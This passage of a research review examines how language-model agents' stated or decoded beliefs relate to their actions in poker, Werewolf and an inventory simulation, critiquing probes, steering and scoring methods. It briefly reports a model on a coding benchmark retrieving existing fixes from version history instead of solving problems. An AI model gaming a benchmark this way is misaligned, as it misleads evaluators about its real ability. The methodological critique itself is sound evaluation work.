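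Memory had a similarly fragile effect. At temperature 0, adding a summary or transcript of earlier hands made play less constant in 9 of the 13 combinations of model and game where a drop was possible. At temperature 0.2, it did so in only 4 of all 15 combinations. The extra text may also have changed the models' replies simply by making the prompt longer. A placebo text of the same length would have tested this.

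The belief results held up much better. At temperature 0.2, average errors ranged from 0.252 to 0.298, and agreement between action and belief ranged from 40% to 54%.

Temperature 0 also prevents an agent from playing some games correctly. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model which always gives its most likely reply can't play a strategy that requires random choices. In Kuhn poker, such an agent either always calls with the queen or always folds it. If it always folds, an opponent with the jack can bluff every time and lose an average of 0.5 chips, instead of the 1 chip it would lose without bluffing. A low score for randomisation at temperature 0 may therefore reflect the evaluator's setting more than the model's understanding.

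### A penalty for reading a weak opponent correctly

If the agent again holds the queen but faces the opponent that always bets, the bet carries no information, so the opponent has the king with probability 0.5. Calling breaks even on average, and folding still loses 1. An agent that has noticed the opponent's habit should state 0.5 and call. Kingston and colleagues' scoring assumes an equilibrium opponent, so it would count that belief as an error of 0.25.

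This matters little in the main runs, where a model without memory can't learn an opponent's habits, but it matters more in the runs with memory. When the models received a transcript of earlier hands, their stated beliefs moved further from the equilibrium posterior: Qwen's error rose from 0.25 to 0.30, OLMo's from 0.28 to 0.34, and Mistral's from 0.29 to 0.36. The transcripts may have confused the models, or the models may have learned something true about the weaker opponents. We can't tell which from these averages, because they combine all four opponents. If the error rose against the always-betting program but stayed level against the CFR+ player, that would suggest learning.

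It was possible to win more by learning from an opponent's past actions. Against the always-betting player in Kuhn poker, a program that counted those actions won an average of 0.14 chips a hand in the first 100 hands and 0.34 afterwards.

The choice of reference can also create errors against a perfect opponent. As *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes, the first player in Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. In one, they never bet, and in another, they bet with every king and a third of their jacks. If you hold the queen and the first player checks, the probability that they hold the king is 0.5 under the first strategy and 0 under the second. An agent that states 0.5 could therefore have an error of 0 or 0.5, depending on which equilibrium the solver found.

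Similarly, a move can differ from the reference move without being worse. The models' actions were within 0.01 of the best available value in 80% of Kuhn decisions and 87% of Leduc decisions, but in only 51% to 65% of decisions in the other three games.

### Larger and newer models

Other work suggests that the mismatch between belief and action is smaller in models that reason before they act. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B in games where players choose numbers and the best choice depends on how many steps ahead the opponent thinks. When the prompt described the opponent, the models' choices almost always fitted the move they had predicted for the opponent in their reasoning. Sonnet's errors came mainly from reasoning one step too few.

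This study took the belief from the same reasoning that led to the action, so the two were more likely to agree than in Kingston and colleagues' study, which used separate calls. They still disagreed when the models had to infer the opponent's level from past moves. The models identified the deepest opponents almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they then chose the default number for a player who doesn't think about the opponent at all, which looks like an action failure.

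In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning brought gpt-oss-20b's actions closer to beliefs decoded from its activations. They tested the model in a maze with nothing hidden.

In full-size poker, newer models are much stronger than the three in the five-game study. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level play from current models that receive relevant poker advice at each decision, and its tests include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) finds that recent reasoning models play better than earlier ones such as GPT-4, which sometimes misread its own cards, but that the recent models vary their actions too little and are probably easy to exploit.

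Most of this evidence is about results. *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, a ranking from November 2026, gives GPT-5.5 a poker rating of 533 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 a rating of 417, with error ranges that don't overlap. We can't tell from the ratings whether Fable judged its opponents' cards less accurately or played its own less well. Full-size poker is far too large for the exact calculation that Kuhn poker allows.

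### A reference that sees only what the agent sees

Scoring against a computed reference can also work in longer tasks, provided the reference uses only information available to the agent. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a model manages an electronics importer's orders for 26 simulated weeks. The model can't see six changing conditions, such as port congestion and the supplier's health, but it sees symptoms such as waiting times and delivery records. Each week it places an order and writes down its reasons.

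Early in a canal crisis, the number of ships passing through falls by the same amount whether the canal has closed or the alarm is false. Given the simulation's probabilities, a closure causes about 71% of these falls. Suppose, with invented costs, that rerouting a shipment costs $100 and being caught by a closure costs $300. A manager who sees only the ship counts should always reroute, at a cost of $100. A reference solution that is given the true state of the canal reroutes only when it has closed, at an average cost of $71. No decision based on the available information could have avoided the $29 difference, but comparing the two costs would make it look like the manager's mistake. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), another inventory benchmark, uses a reference with perfect information but labels it non-causal, meaning that it uses facts that aren't yet available.

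Deb and Krishnan's reference sees the same weekly report as the model. It uses Bayes' rule to update a probability for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. The lower benchmark is a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level and ignores all symptoms. The skill score places the model's cost between the two:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple rule}}-C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{simple rule}}-C_{\text{reference}}}$$

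In one run the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Sonnet's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the model would have done better by ignoring the symptoms.

Each of four models played the same 50 simulated histories once, in runs completed in July 2026:

| Model | Hidden problems named, of 283 | Average delay | Mean skill |
|---|---|---|---|
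| GPT-5.4 | 248 (88%) | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 250 (88%) | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 246 (87%) | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 237 (84%) | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

The models recognised problems about equally well and quickly, but their costs differed greatly. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on a correct diagnosis. In one run, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure but bought so much protection that it was still paying for it after the two-week closure ended.

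The evidence for equally good diagnosis is weaker than the table suggests, because the scoring ignores false alarms. A model that reported a problem with freight prices every week would be credited with detecting every freight problem immediately. DeepSeek and Grok named problems fastest and spent the most, but frequent false alarms could also produce that pattern. Counting the problems each model named in calm weeks would test this.

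Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference also has one advantage. It uses the exact probabilities with which conditions change, while the model gets only a description in words. A model might see that the port is congested but underestimate how long this will last, and the skill score would reflect that misjudgement. Putting the probabilities in the prompt would remove this advantage.

A model can also name a problem without understanding its effects. In another run, Sonnet had no stock left and recognised that the port was congested, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on the way. The congestion was holding up some of those units. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. But Sonnet may have misunderstood how congestion delays shipments, in which case ordering nothing was consistent with what it believed.

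## Probing open-weight models: what they encode, say and do

The five-game study could test only indirectly whether a model acts on a better belief than it states. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, a study from May 2026. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all far behind the best models of December 2026, in three kinds of game:

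- Repeated matrix games, in which two players choose A or B at the same time and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know.
- A larger Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- The Chameleon, in which four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, sees only a list of 16 candidate words and has to blend in.

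### Decoding a belief and asking for one

To decode the model's belief about its opponent in the matrix games, the researchers trained a linear probe:

1. They generated 4,000 games with random payoffs, random opponents and up to 30 rounds of history.
2. The model read each game's prompt. The researchers recorded its activations *h* in one layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose an action.
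3. On 65% of the games, they fitted the weights *W* and *b* so that softmax(*Wh* + *b*), which turns the activations into probabilities, came as close as possible to the opponent's true strategy. The model itself stayed the same.
4. They used another 15% of the games to pick the layer and training settings, and the remaining 20% to score the probe.

For comparison, they gave the model the same game but asked it about the opponent's strategy instead of asking for a move. The model had to reply with only the answer, so it could not reason in writing.

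The probes were more accurate than the verbal answers on four of five targets: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's poker card and the identity of the chameleon. Some verbal answers were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found a similar weakness in the beliefs Llama 3.1 70B stated about two-player poker. The 1,084 beliefs were slightly closer to a posterior calculated from the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's bets.

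Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models form accurate beliefs that they don't faithfully report. Part of the difference, though, may come from what the probe learns in training. The software draws each opponent's probability of playing A uniformly between 0 and 1. If an opponent has played A in *k* of *n* rounds, the average of the posterior is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After a single A, this gives 2/3. The model isn't told how the software draws opponents, and it is asked for the "most likely policy", which after a single A is to play A every time. A probe trained on 2,600 true strategies can learn to give more moderate estimates. This advantage shrinks as the history gets longer. In poker, the probe is trained on 1,300 games with the hidden cards revealed, so it can learn how these particular models bet.

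As in Deb and Krishnan's inventory task, the comparison would be fairer if both sides had the same information, for example if the model's prompt included some of the labelled games.

Verbal answers did better than the internal readout on only one target, the secret word in The Chameleon, and that result fits this explanation. The researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for the word. They say this is because the words have no order, but the bigger obstacle is probably that each of more than 70 categories has its own 16 words. They instead measured how closely the model's activations matched its internal representation of each candidate word. This method isn't trained on labelled games and may be a poor way to read the model's belief, so the result doesn't show that the model's stated belief about the word was better than its internal one.

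### Whether the probe does the reasoning

A probe can also find an answer that the model never computed. If the activations record every past move and nothing else, a probe that counts the A moves will recover the opponent's strategy, even if the model never counted them.

The danger is greater with more flexible probes. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model on simulated poker hands and used probes to decode the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a two-layer network about 98%. The rank follows from the visible cards, so the two-layer probe may have computed some of it rather than read it from the model.

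Sobotka and colleagues kept their main probes linear for this reason. As a control for Llama in the matrix games, they also trained a linear predictor on the payoffs and past actions, without the model's activations. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's result there is weak evidence that Llama had estimated the strategy. The predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium or on which of two known types the opponent was, while the probe did well on both.

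This is good evidence that the activations contain more than a list of observations, since no linear formula can compute these answers from the raw numbers. It doesn't quite show that Llama had computed the answers, because any large network combines its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe might be able to construct an equilibrium from those combinations. Probing an untrained network of the same design would test this. The control also doesn't cover poker or The Chameleon.

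### Inference over more steps

Sobotka and colleagues tested how accurate the models' beliefs remained when inference took more steps. They told the models that the opponent was one of two types, varied what the models had to work out to identify the type, and decoded the models' beliefs about it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The study prints a sample prompt for each version. Applying Bayes' rule to those samples shows how often a perfect reasoner would identify the type after eight rounds:

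| Steps | How the types differ | Chance of A in the sample, type 1 and type 2 | Perfect reasoner on the sample | Decoded accuracy, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each has one known strategy | 28% and 63% | 85% | Above 75% |
| 2 | Each has one strategy for blue rounds and one for red | Blue: 50% and 80%; red: 82% and 5% | 98%, with four rounds of each colour | Below 65% |
| 3 | Each plays the equilibrium of a different payoff table | 51% and 70% | 72% | At most about 65%, sometimes near chance |

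The decline from one step to two looks like a real inference failure, because the models did worse even though the sample two-step game offers better evidence. In the three-step sample, the types behave so similarly that even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong, so some of the low accuracy there may reflect weak evidence. These are single examples, and the average game may differ. Reporting the accuracy of the exact posterior for every game would show how much of the decline is due to the models rather than weak evidence.

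Llama's belief about the opponent's type was least accurate in the three-step games, but in a follow-up test it chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time in those games, more often than in the one-step games. The researchers suggest that Llama acted directly on the past moves and the payoff table without working out the type. A high best-response rate may also depend on how the software scores ties, because both actions have the same expected payoff against an opponent who mixes A and B at equilibrium. In the sample three-step game, A and B are each worth about 6.4 points against the first type and 6.1 against the second.

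### Order and the drift from Bayes' rule

When an opponent's strategy is fixed, the order of its past moves carries no information. Yet by round 15, a probe trained on Llama's activations could recover the opponent's first and latest moves almost perfectly after only about 20 passes through its training data, and needed more passes for the moves in between.

Sobotka and colleagues compare this with people's tendency to remember the start and end of a list, and warn that an opponent could exploit it by behaving well at those points. The warning goes beyond the evidence, because a move that is easy to decode may have little influence on the model's belief. A direct test would be to shuffle the same moves and check whether the belief or the action changes.

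The researchers measured how beliefs change as new evidence arrives by comparing the actual changes in log-odds with those that Bayes' rule predicts. In the one-step sample, an A is 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 times as likely from the second type as from the first, so each new A should multiply the odds on the second type by 2.25, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15.

For decoded beliefs, the correlation between the two fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by turn 3 of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's updates in the matrix games were about the right size at first but later became too small.

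Part of this decline could come from the probe. As evidence accumulates, the correct odds can become extreme, and an imperfect probe may not reproduce them. But the correlation for stated beliefs also declined over time, so the probe is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Changing the belief to see if the action changes

A fact can be decodable from a model's activations without affecting what the model does. To test for such an effect, Sobotka and colleagues used activation steering, in which a chosen vector is added to the activations as the model runs. They used the probe's weights as the vector, for example to push the model towards representing its poker opponent as holding a high card. They then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent really did have such a card.

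In the matrix games, steering moved choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was about 50%. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt changed the models' choices much more than steering did, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

The 70% result suggests that the decoded belief has some influence on choices. It is harder to tell why the effect is weak, because the direction that best predicts a belief may not be the one the model uses when it acts. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the model would still be failing to use available information. That is a reasonable reply if the aim is to explain low payoffs, but it is less helpful to an evaluator using the probe to decide whether a false statement was a lie, because then the decoded belief has to be the one behind the model's behaviour.

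Other experiments show that the effect of an edit depends heavily on the task and the kind of edit. When Okcu and colleagues tried to steer gpt-oss-20b towards particular moves in their maze, their steering vector produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random vector. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8%. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct changed the move in at least 90% of cases when the model's confidence was 95% or lower, and in 62.5% when it was higher.

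Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, had much more success editing a belief. They gave six small open models long strings of letters from a random process with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the posterior over those states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Replacing the decoded belief with an unrelated one made the models' predictions of the next letter substantially worse, while substituting a suitable belief left them about as good as before. A linearly decodable belief can therefore affect a model's output. In a game, the model also has to combine the belief with the payoffs, and it can fail at that step too.

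### What the payoff result measures

In the study, always playing the best response to the decoded belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the matrix games. This can't mean that the models ignored their beliefs almost every time, because even a coin toss picks the better of two actions half the time.

The explanation is in the comparison. Sobotka and colleagues compare the best response with the model's mixed policy, the probabilities that it gives to the two actions. Suppose the model gives the better action probability *p*, and this action is worth *d* points more than the other. Always choosing it then gains

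$$(1-p)\,d$$

This is above zero whenever *p* is less than 1. Even if the model gives the better action a probability of 0.99, the game counts as one where the best response would have done better. If the decoded belief points to the worse action, the comparison shows a loss, however well or badly the model plays. The 95% figure is therefore roughly how often the decoded belief points to the better action, and a model that chose at random would get the same figure. The average gain is more informative about the model's choices.

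Many of these games also don't require a belief about the opponent. When all the payoffs are random, half of the games have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. In the study's sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has probably misread or ignored the payoff table. Any belief leads to the better action in such games, so an overall rate of 95% requires the belief to point to the better action in only about 90% of the others. These games may also have weakened the steering results, because changing the belief shouldn't change the best action. Scoring the two kinds of game separately would help distinguish misread payoffs from unused beliefs.

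One cause of Llama's bad choices was a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter A rather than the option's position. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias.

### Reworded games and newer models

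Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether their findings depended on the abstract wording of the games. They recast the matrix game as a chief executive choosing a business strategy, and The Chameleon as a search for a rival's agent among four financial analysts who share a passphrase. Probes were still more accurate than verbal answers, except on the secret word, and beliefs still became less accurate over more steps and drifted from Bayes' rule. The smaller models were much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy and the secret word. The researchers conclude that neither gap they found comes from the abstract wording. But they reran only the tests of how models form and update beliefs, so they did not test the link between belief and action in the realistic versions.

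Closed models don't expose their activations, so the tests of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered only their stated beliefs. GPT-5 and Sonnet, which could reason before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test. They also did better with two steps than with one, as a good reasoner should if the extra evidence helps. Their updates still drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly, and most of the letter bias disappeared. The ban on written reasoning may therefore partly explain the open models' poor verbal answers.

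GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason first, made few bad choices in the two-action games. Playing the best response to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, compared with 28.1% of three-action games. Having more ways to go wrong can't explain this threefold increase, because a player choosing at random would go wrong only a third more often with three actions than with two (2/3 of the time instead of 1/2).

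Stated beliefs also predict decisions well in other tests of capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a given player in a Werewolf transcript was the werewolf. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out if this were the last round. They inferred a single number for the model's belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the inferred belief. The decisions were hypothetical and made in separate prompts, so the result may not carry over to a live game where the model has to speak to other players.

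### Acting on a stated conclusion

A model's action may not follow from its written reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reported this "knowing–doing" gap in poker. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tried to find where this gap arises by checking, for each decision in Texas Hold'em, whether the agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched that conclusion. Wang tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

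The agents' actions almost always matched their conclusions. When agents wrote their decision on a labelled line, the action differed from that decision in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek. A parser that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" gave mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, because it often picked up an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected. Without the labelled line, an evaluator would have mistaken this interface fault for an action failure. The comparison is cleaner for Flash-Lite, because Haiku's two error ranges imply very different numbers of decisions, so its two figures probably come from different prompts.

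This agreement is easy to achieve, because the agent writes the labelled decision and the action in the same reply and only has to repeat itself. The other players don't see the labelled line, so the agent has no reason to lie in it. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent's actions would match its public statements in a game such as Werewolf.

The conclusions matched the reasoning less well. In a further run, Haiku had to write down its equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 but called, although the rule required a raise. Such departures made up 33.4% of Haiku's 653 classifiable errors, but only 8.4%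 of DeepSeek's. Bad estimates made up 37.8% of Haiku's errors, and close decisions the rest.

Wang describes these departures as invalid inferences from the agent's own rule. But the prompt supplied the rule and told Haiku to write it out, so Haiku may never have adopted it. The rule is also a poor one for poker. When checking is free, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Haiku justified its call by saying that its hand was weak against several opponents, and calling may have been better poker than following the rule.

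The rule also helps to explain why 99.5% of departures were towards caution, since a player who ignores an instruction to raise can only act more cautiously. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and ignore other considerations, departures fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Haiku could therefore follow the rule in many of the cases where it had not, which makes a deliberate departure more likely than a failure to work out what the rule required.

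## Nine-player Werewolf: sealed information, audit records and server failures

Evaluators can have software outside the model keep an estimate of the hidden roles and compare each move with that estimate, instead of decoding the model's belief or asking the model to state it. A July 2026 study did this in 1,080 games of Werewolf between nine agents, all running on deepseek-chat. The researchers also controlled what each agent could see and logged every repair the software made to an agent's reply.

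### From the engine to the agent and back

Three werewolves play against a seer, a witch, a hunter and three villagers. The witch can poison a player at night, which helps the werewolves if the victim is innocent.

Only the engine holds the full list of roles. Before each decision, a program writes the agent its own prompt, containing the public events, the private events its role may see, the living players and the legal actions. A villager can't use knowledge of who the werewolves are, because that information never enters its prompt. A simpler design would show every agent the full state and tell it to ignore what its character doesn't know, but that depends on the model following the instruction.

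After the parser extracts a move from the agent's reply, a validator checks that the move is legal for that role at that point in the game. If parsing or validation fails, a fallback policy picks a safe legal move where it can, and the software records the substitution. In the 200 games of the main condition, the agents made 11,724 decisions and the fallback replaced 28 of them. No call to the model failed. The software also caught one reply that would have exposed an agent's private reasoning.

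### How a leak or a hidden fallback misleads

Sealed prompts don't stop players from leaking information. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, mafia agents sometimes let their reasoning slip into public messages and so revealed their teammates. If a villager read such a message and voted for one of those teammates, a score for correct votes would count this as good inference, even though the mafia agent had given away the answer. Several teams fixed the problem by having the model reason in a marked private block. According to *MINDGAMES*, the harness removed this block before the other players saw the message.

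Coding tests show how much a leak can inflate a score. Cursor, which develops coding agents, audited Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the existing fix rather than working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed the leak for all of those successes, so it could apparently solve most of those problems without it.

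A fallback can also hide a bad decision. Suppose the witch decides to poison an innocent player but names the target in a form the parser can't read, and the fallback skips her turn. A log that shows only the final moves would make her look cautious. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by keeping the original reply, as the organisers of the *MINDGAMES* competition did for every invalid move.

The same care applies when a model does the scoring. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating agents, reports 414 failures in the evaluation software, including 220 content blocks and 187 outputs that the software couldn't parse. The system retried or rerouted these scoring calls and logged the failures separately, so they didn't count against the agents. Rerouting may still affect the scores, because if content blocks mostly hit transcripts full of threats and lies, a different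 judge may score those transcripts.

### Keeping a belief outside the model

For each agent in the nine-player study, the software keeps a probability for every role that each other player might have. It updates these probabilities after claims, votes, deaths and any private observations the agent is allowed to make. It uses the true roles only after the game, to score the record.

The updates work on log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When an event *e* comes from a source *s*, agent *i*'s log-odds that player *j* has role *r* change by

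$$\Delta_{i,j,r}=w(e)\cdot d(e,r)\cdot c_i(s)$$

Here *w* is the weight of that type of event, *d* is the direction it points for that role, and *c* is how credible the agent finds the source. The paper doesn't give values for these factors, so the values below are invented.

A villager knows that three of the other eight players are werewolves, so the villager's initial probability that Player 5 is a werewolf is 0.375, or odds of 0.6. Someone who claims to be the seer then accuses Player 5. If the accusation has a weight of 1.5 and a direction of +1, and the speaker has a credibility of 0.8, the log-odds rise by the product of the three, 1.2. This multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and raises the probability to 0.67. If the speaker's credibility were only 0.2, the log-odds would rise by 0.3 and the probability would reach 0.45.

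The claim also changes the speaker's record. It can raise both the probability that the speaker is the seer and the probability that they are a werewolf pretending to be the seer, so a single suspicion score couldn't represent the change.

Bayes' rule also adds a number to the log-odds, but that number has to reflect how much more likely the event is if the player has the role than if they don't. The researchers chose their factors by hand and call the method a heuristic. If credibility can't fall below zero, for instance, an accusation from an almost certain werewolf can never lower suspicion of its target, although it usually should. If a second player merely echoed the accusation and the software counted it again at full strength, the probability would rise to 0.87 without new evidence. The software has a rule for duplicates, but the paper doesn't specify it.

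*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues) instead estimates players' roles using constraints and information theory. Constraints help because the number of werewolves is fixed, so evidence against Player 5 should make everyone else slightly less suspect. A program that considers only role assignments with exactly three werewolves makes that adjustment automatically.

### The 1,080 games

The software can keep the record hidden, for analysis only, or put a summary of it in an agent's prompt. The researchers compared eight conditions:

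| Who saw the record | Games | Good side's win rate | Actions matching the record's top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 0.390 | 21% |
| Good side only | 150 | 0.253 | 37% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 | 9% |
| Everyone, with a simpler update rule | 120 | 0.333 | 20% |
| Everyone, with advice to follow the record when it is confident | 80 | 0.412 | 25% |
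| Everyone, with a stronger instruction to follow it | 80 | 0.362 | 28% |
| Everyone, under heavy server load | 100 | 0.300 | 28% |

The main comparison is between the first two rows. Both conditions used the same 200 random seeds, so each game without the record can be paired with one that had it. The good side won 41 games without the record and 78 with it. In 58 pairs it won only with the record, and in 21 it won only without. If the record made no difference, those 79 pairs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

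A shared seed doesn't fix what the model writes, though. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores on a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and still varied somewhat at temperature 0. The Werewolf agents ran at temperature 0.6. Some of the 79 pairs would probably have had different winners even if both games had used the same prompts, so no single pair shows that the record changed a result. Running one condition twice on the same seeds would show how often the winner changes when the prompts don't.

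The witch also used her poison less often with the record. Without it, she used the poison in 29 games and hit a good player in 22 of them. With it, she used the poison in 11 games and hit a good player in 4. She hit a werewolf seven times in both conditions, so she made fewer mistakes without catching fewer werewolves. Even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had turned a loss into a win, they would explain only about half of the 37 extra wins.

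The 28 fallbacks are a tiny share of the 11,724 decisions, but they could matter here because there were only 18 fewer poisonings. If several fallbacks replaced a malformed poisoning with a skipped turn, part of the witch's apparent caution came from an interface fault. Counting fallbacks by role in both conditions would settle this.

### Why an agent departs from the record

When everyone saw the record, agents chose its top suspect only about 21% of the time. Choosing someone else can be a mistake, as when a villager ignores strong evidence against Player 5. It can also be justified, for example if the agent noticed a contradiction in a speech that the software didn't record as an event. A werewolf may choose someone else to deceive the village.

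The 21% figure is misleading because it combines the two sides. A werewolf knows its teammates, so they should be at the top of its list of suspects. The measure apparently counts a werewolf as ignoring the record when it protects them, as it normally should, and as following the record when it votes against one to look innocent. This would explain why the rate was only 9% when just the werewolves saw the record, compared with 37% when just the good side did. With eight other players alive, a random choice would match the top suspect one time in eight.

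For the good side, departing from the record still isn't strong evidence of bad reasoning, because the record was weak and an agent that disagreed with it may well have been right. When only the good side saw the record, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random pick at the start of the game. The average probability the record gave real werewolves was only 0.043 higher than the average it gave everyone else.

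A departure isn't necessarily an action failure either. The software generated the belief in the record, whereas the models in the five small games stated their own beliefs. To show that an agent acted against its own belief, an evaluator would first have to show that the agent agreed with the record.

### Why the researchers claim only an association

The win rate nearly doubled, but the researchers don't claim that better beliefs caused the increase. One reason is that their baseline removed the probabilities from the prompt but kept the rest, which was designed around them. The baseline agents may have played worse because they were told how to use information they didn't have.

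The researchers propose two further controls. One is a prompt written from the start without a belief section. If the good side also won about 39% of games with that prompt, it would suggest that the original baseline was simply a bad prompt. The other keeps the belief section but shuffles the probabilities. If shuffled probabilities worked as well as the real ones, it would suggest that the content of the beliefs didn't matter.

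Other work shows that a prompt about beliefs can help without any outside record. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) prompted five models of up to 14 billion parameters to keep explicit beliefs about hidden roles. The good side's win rate in Werewolf rose for all five, by 1 to 9 percentage points.

The other reason for caution is that the good side seemed to benefit more when only the werewolves saw the record than when only the good side saw it. If the record worked by improving its readers' inferences, the opposite should have happened. But the good side won 47 of 150 games in the first case and 38 of 150 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Fisher exact test, *p* ≈ 0.3).

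The rise from 0.205 with no record to 0.313 when only the werewolves had one is harder to dismiss (*p* is about 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The summary may have hurt the werewolves by listing their own teammates as the top suspects, which could have made them more willing to accuse one another. Counting werewolves' votes against teammates in the existing logs, with and without the summary, could test this.

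### Telling agents to follow the record

If the record contains useful information that agents rarely follow, a stronger instruction to follow it might help. The researchers tested this in 80 pairs of games. One prompt encouraged agents to follow the record when its confidence was high, and the other demanded this more forcefully. The good side won 33 games with the milder prompt and 29 with the stronger one, a difference well within chance. The researchers rejected the stronger instruction and suggested that the record often gave agents no clear suspect to act on.

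That explanation is plausible, but the experiment barely tested it, because the stronger instruction raised the share of matching actions only from 25% to 28%. The software could instead cast each good player's vote for the top suspect. Judging by the 49% figure, about half of those votes would hit a werewolf, so the policy would help only if the agents' own votes were less accurate.

### When the server is overloaded

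Running many games at once can overload a model provider's servers and make calls time out. These timeouts can hurt one side more than the other. If the witch's call fails, the fallback may skip her turn, and the village loses her powers for that night. If one werewolf's call fails, the other werewolves can still choose a victim. The village would then lose more often, and an evaluator could mistake the server problem for worse reasoning.

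To guard against this, the researchers log failed calls, retries, fallbacks and the number of tasks running at once. They separately analyse any condition with an unusual error rate. They also repeated the main condition with 32 simultaneous tasks instead of 4. No calls failed at either level, so failed calls can't explain the main result.

Load may still have had an effect. The good side won 30% of the high-load games, compared with 39% at low load. That could be chance (*p* is about 0.16), but the gap is about half the size of the main effect. Agents also followed the record more often under high load (28%, compared with 21% at low load). The two runs may have differed in some way that an error count doesn't capture. Pairing them by seed, as in the main comparison, would give a better test.

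Error rates are also a poor guide to how much a score has changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers gave a Claude model up to three times the computing resources that a coding benchmark specified. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits raised the score 6 points above its level when the specified limits were strictly enforced, partly because the model could use methods that needed more memory.

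*MINDGAMES* suggests treating a ranking as a measure of how well agents survive other agents' errors if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length. This threshold is sensible for overall rankings, but a much lower error rate can distort a finding about a rare action such as the witch's poison.

### Rating whether a belief was justified

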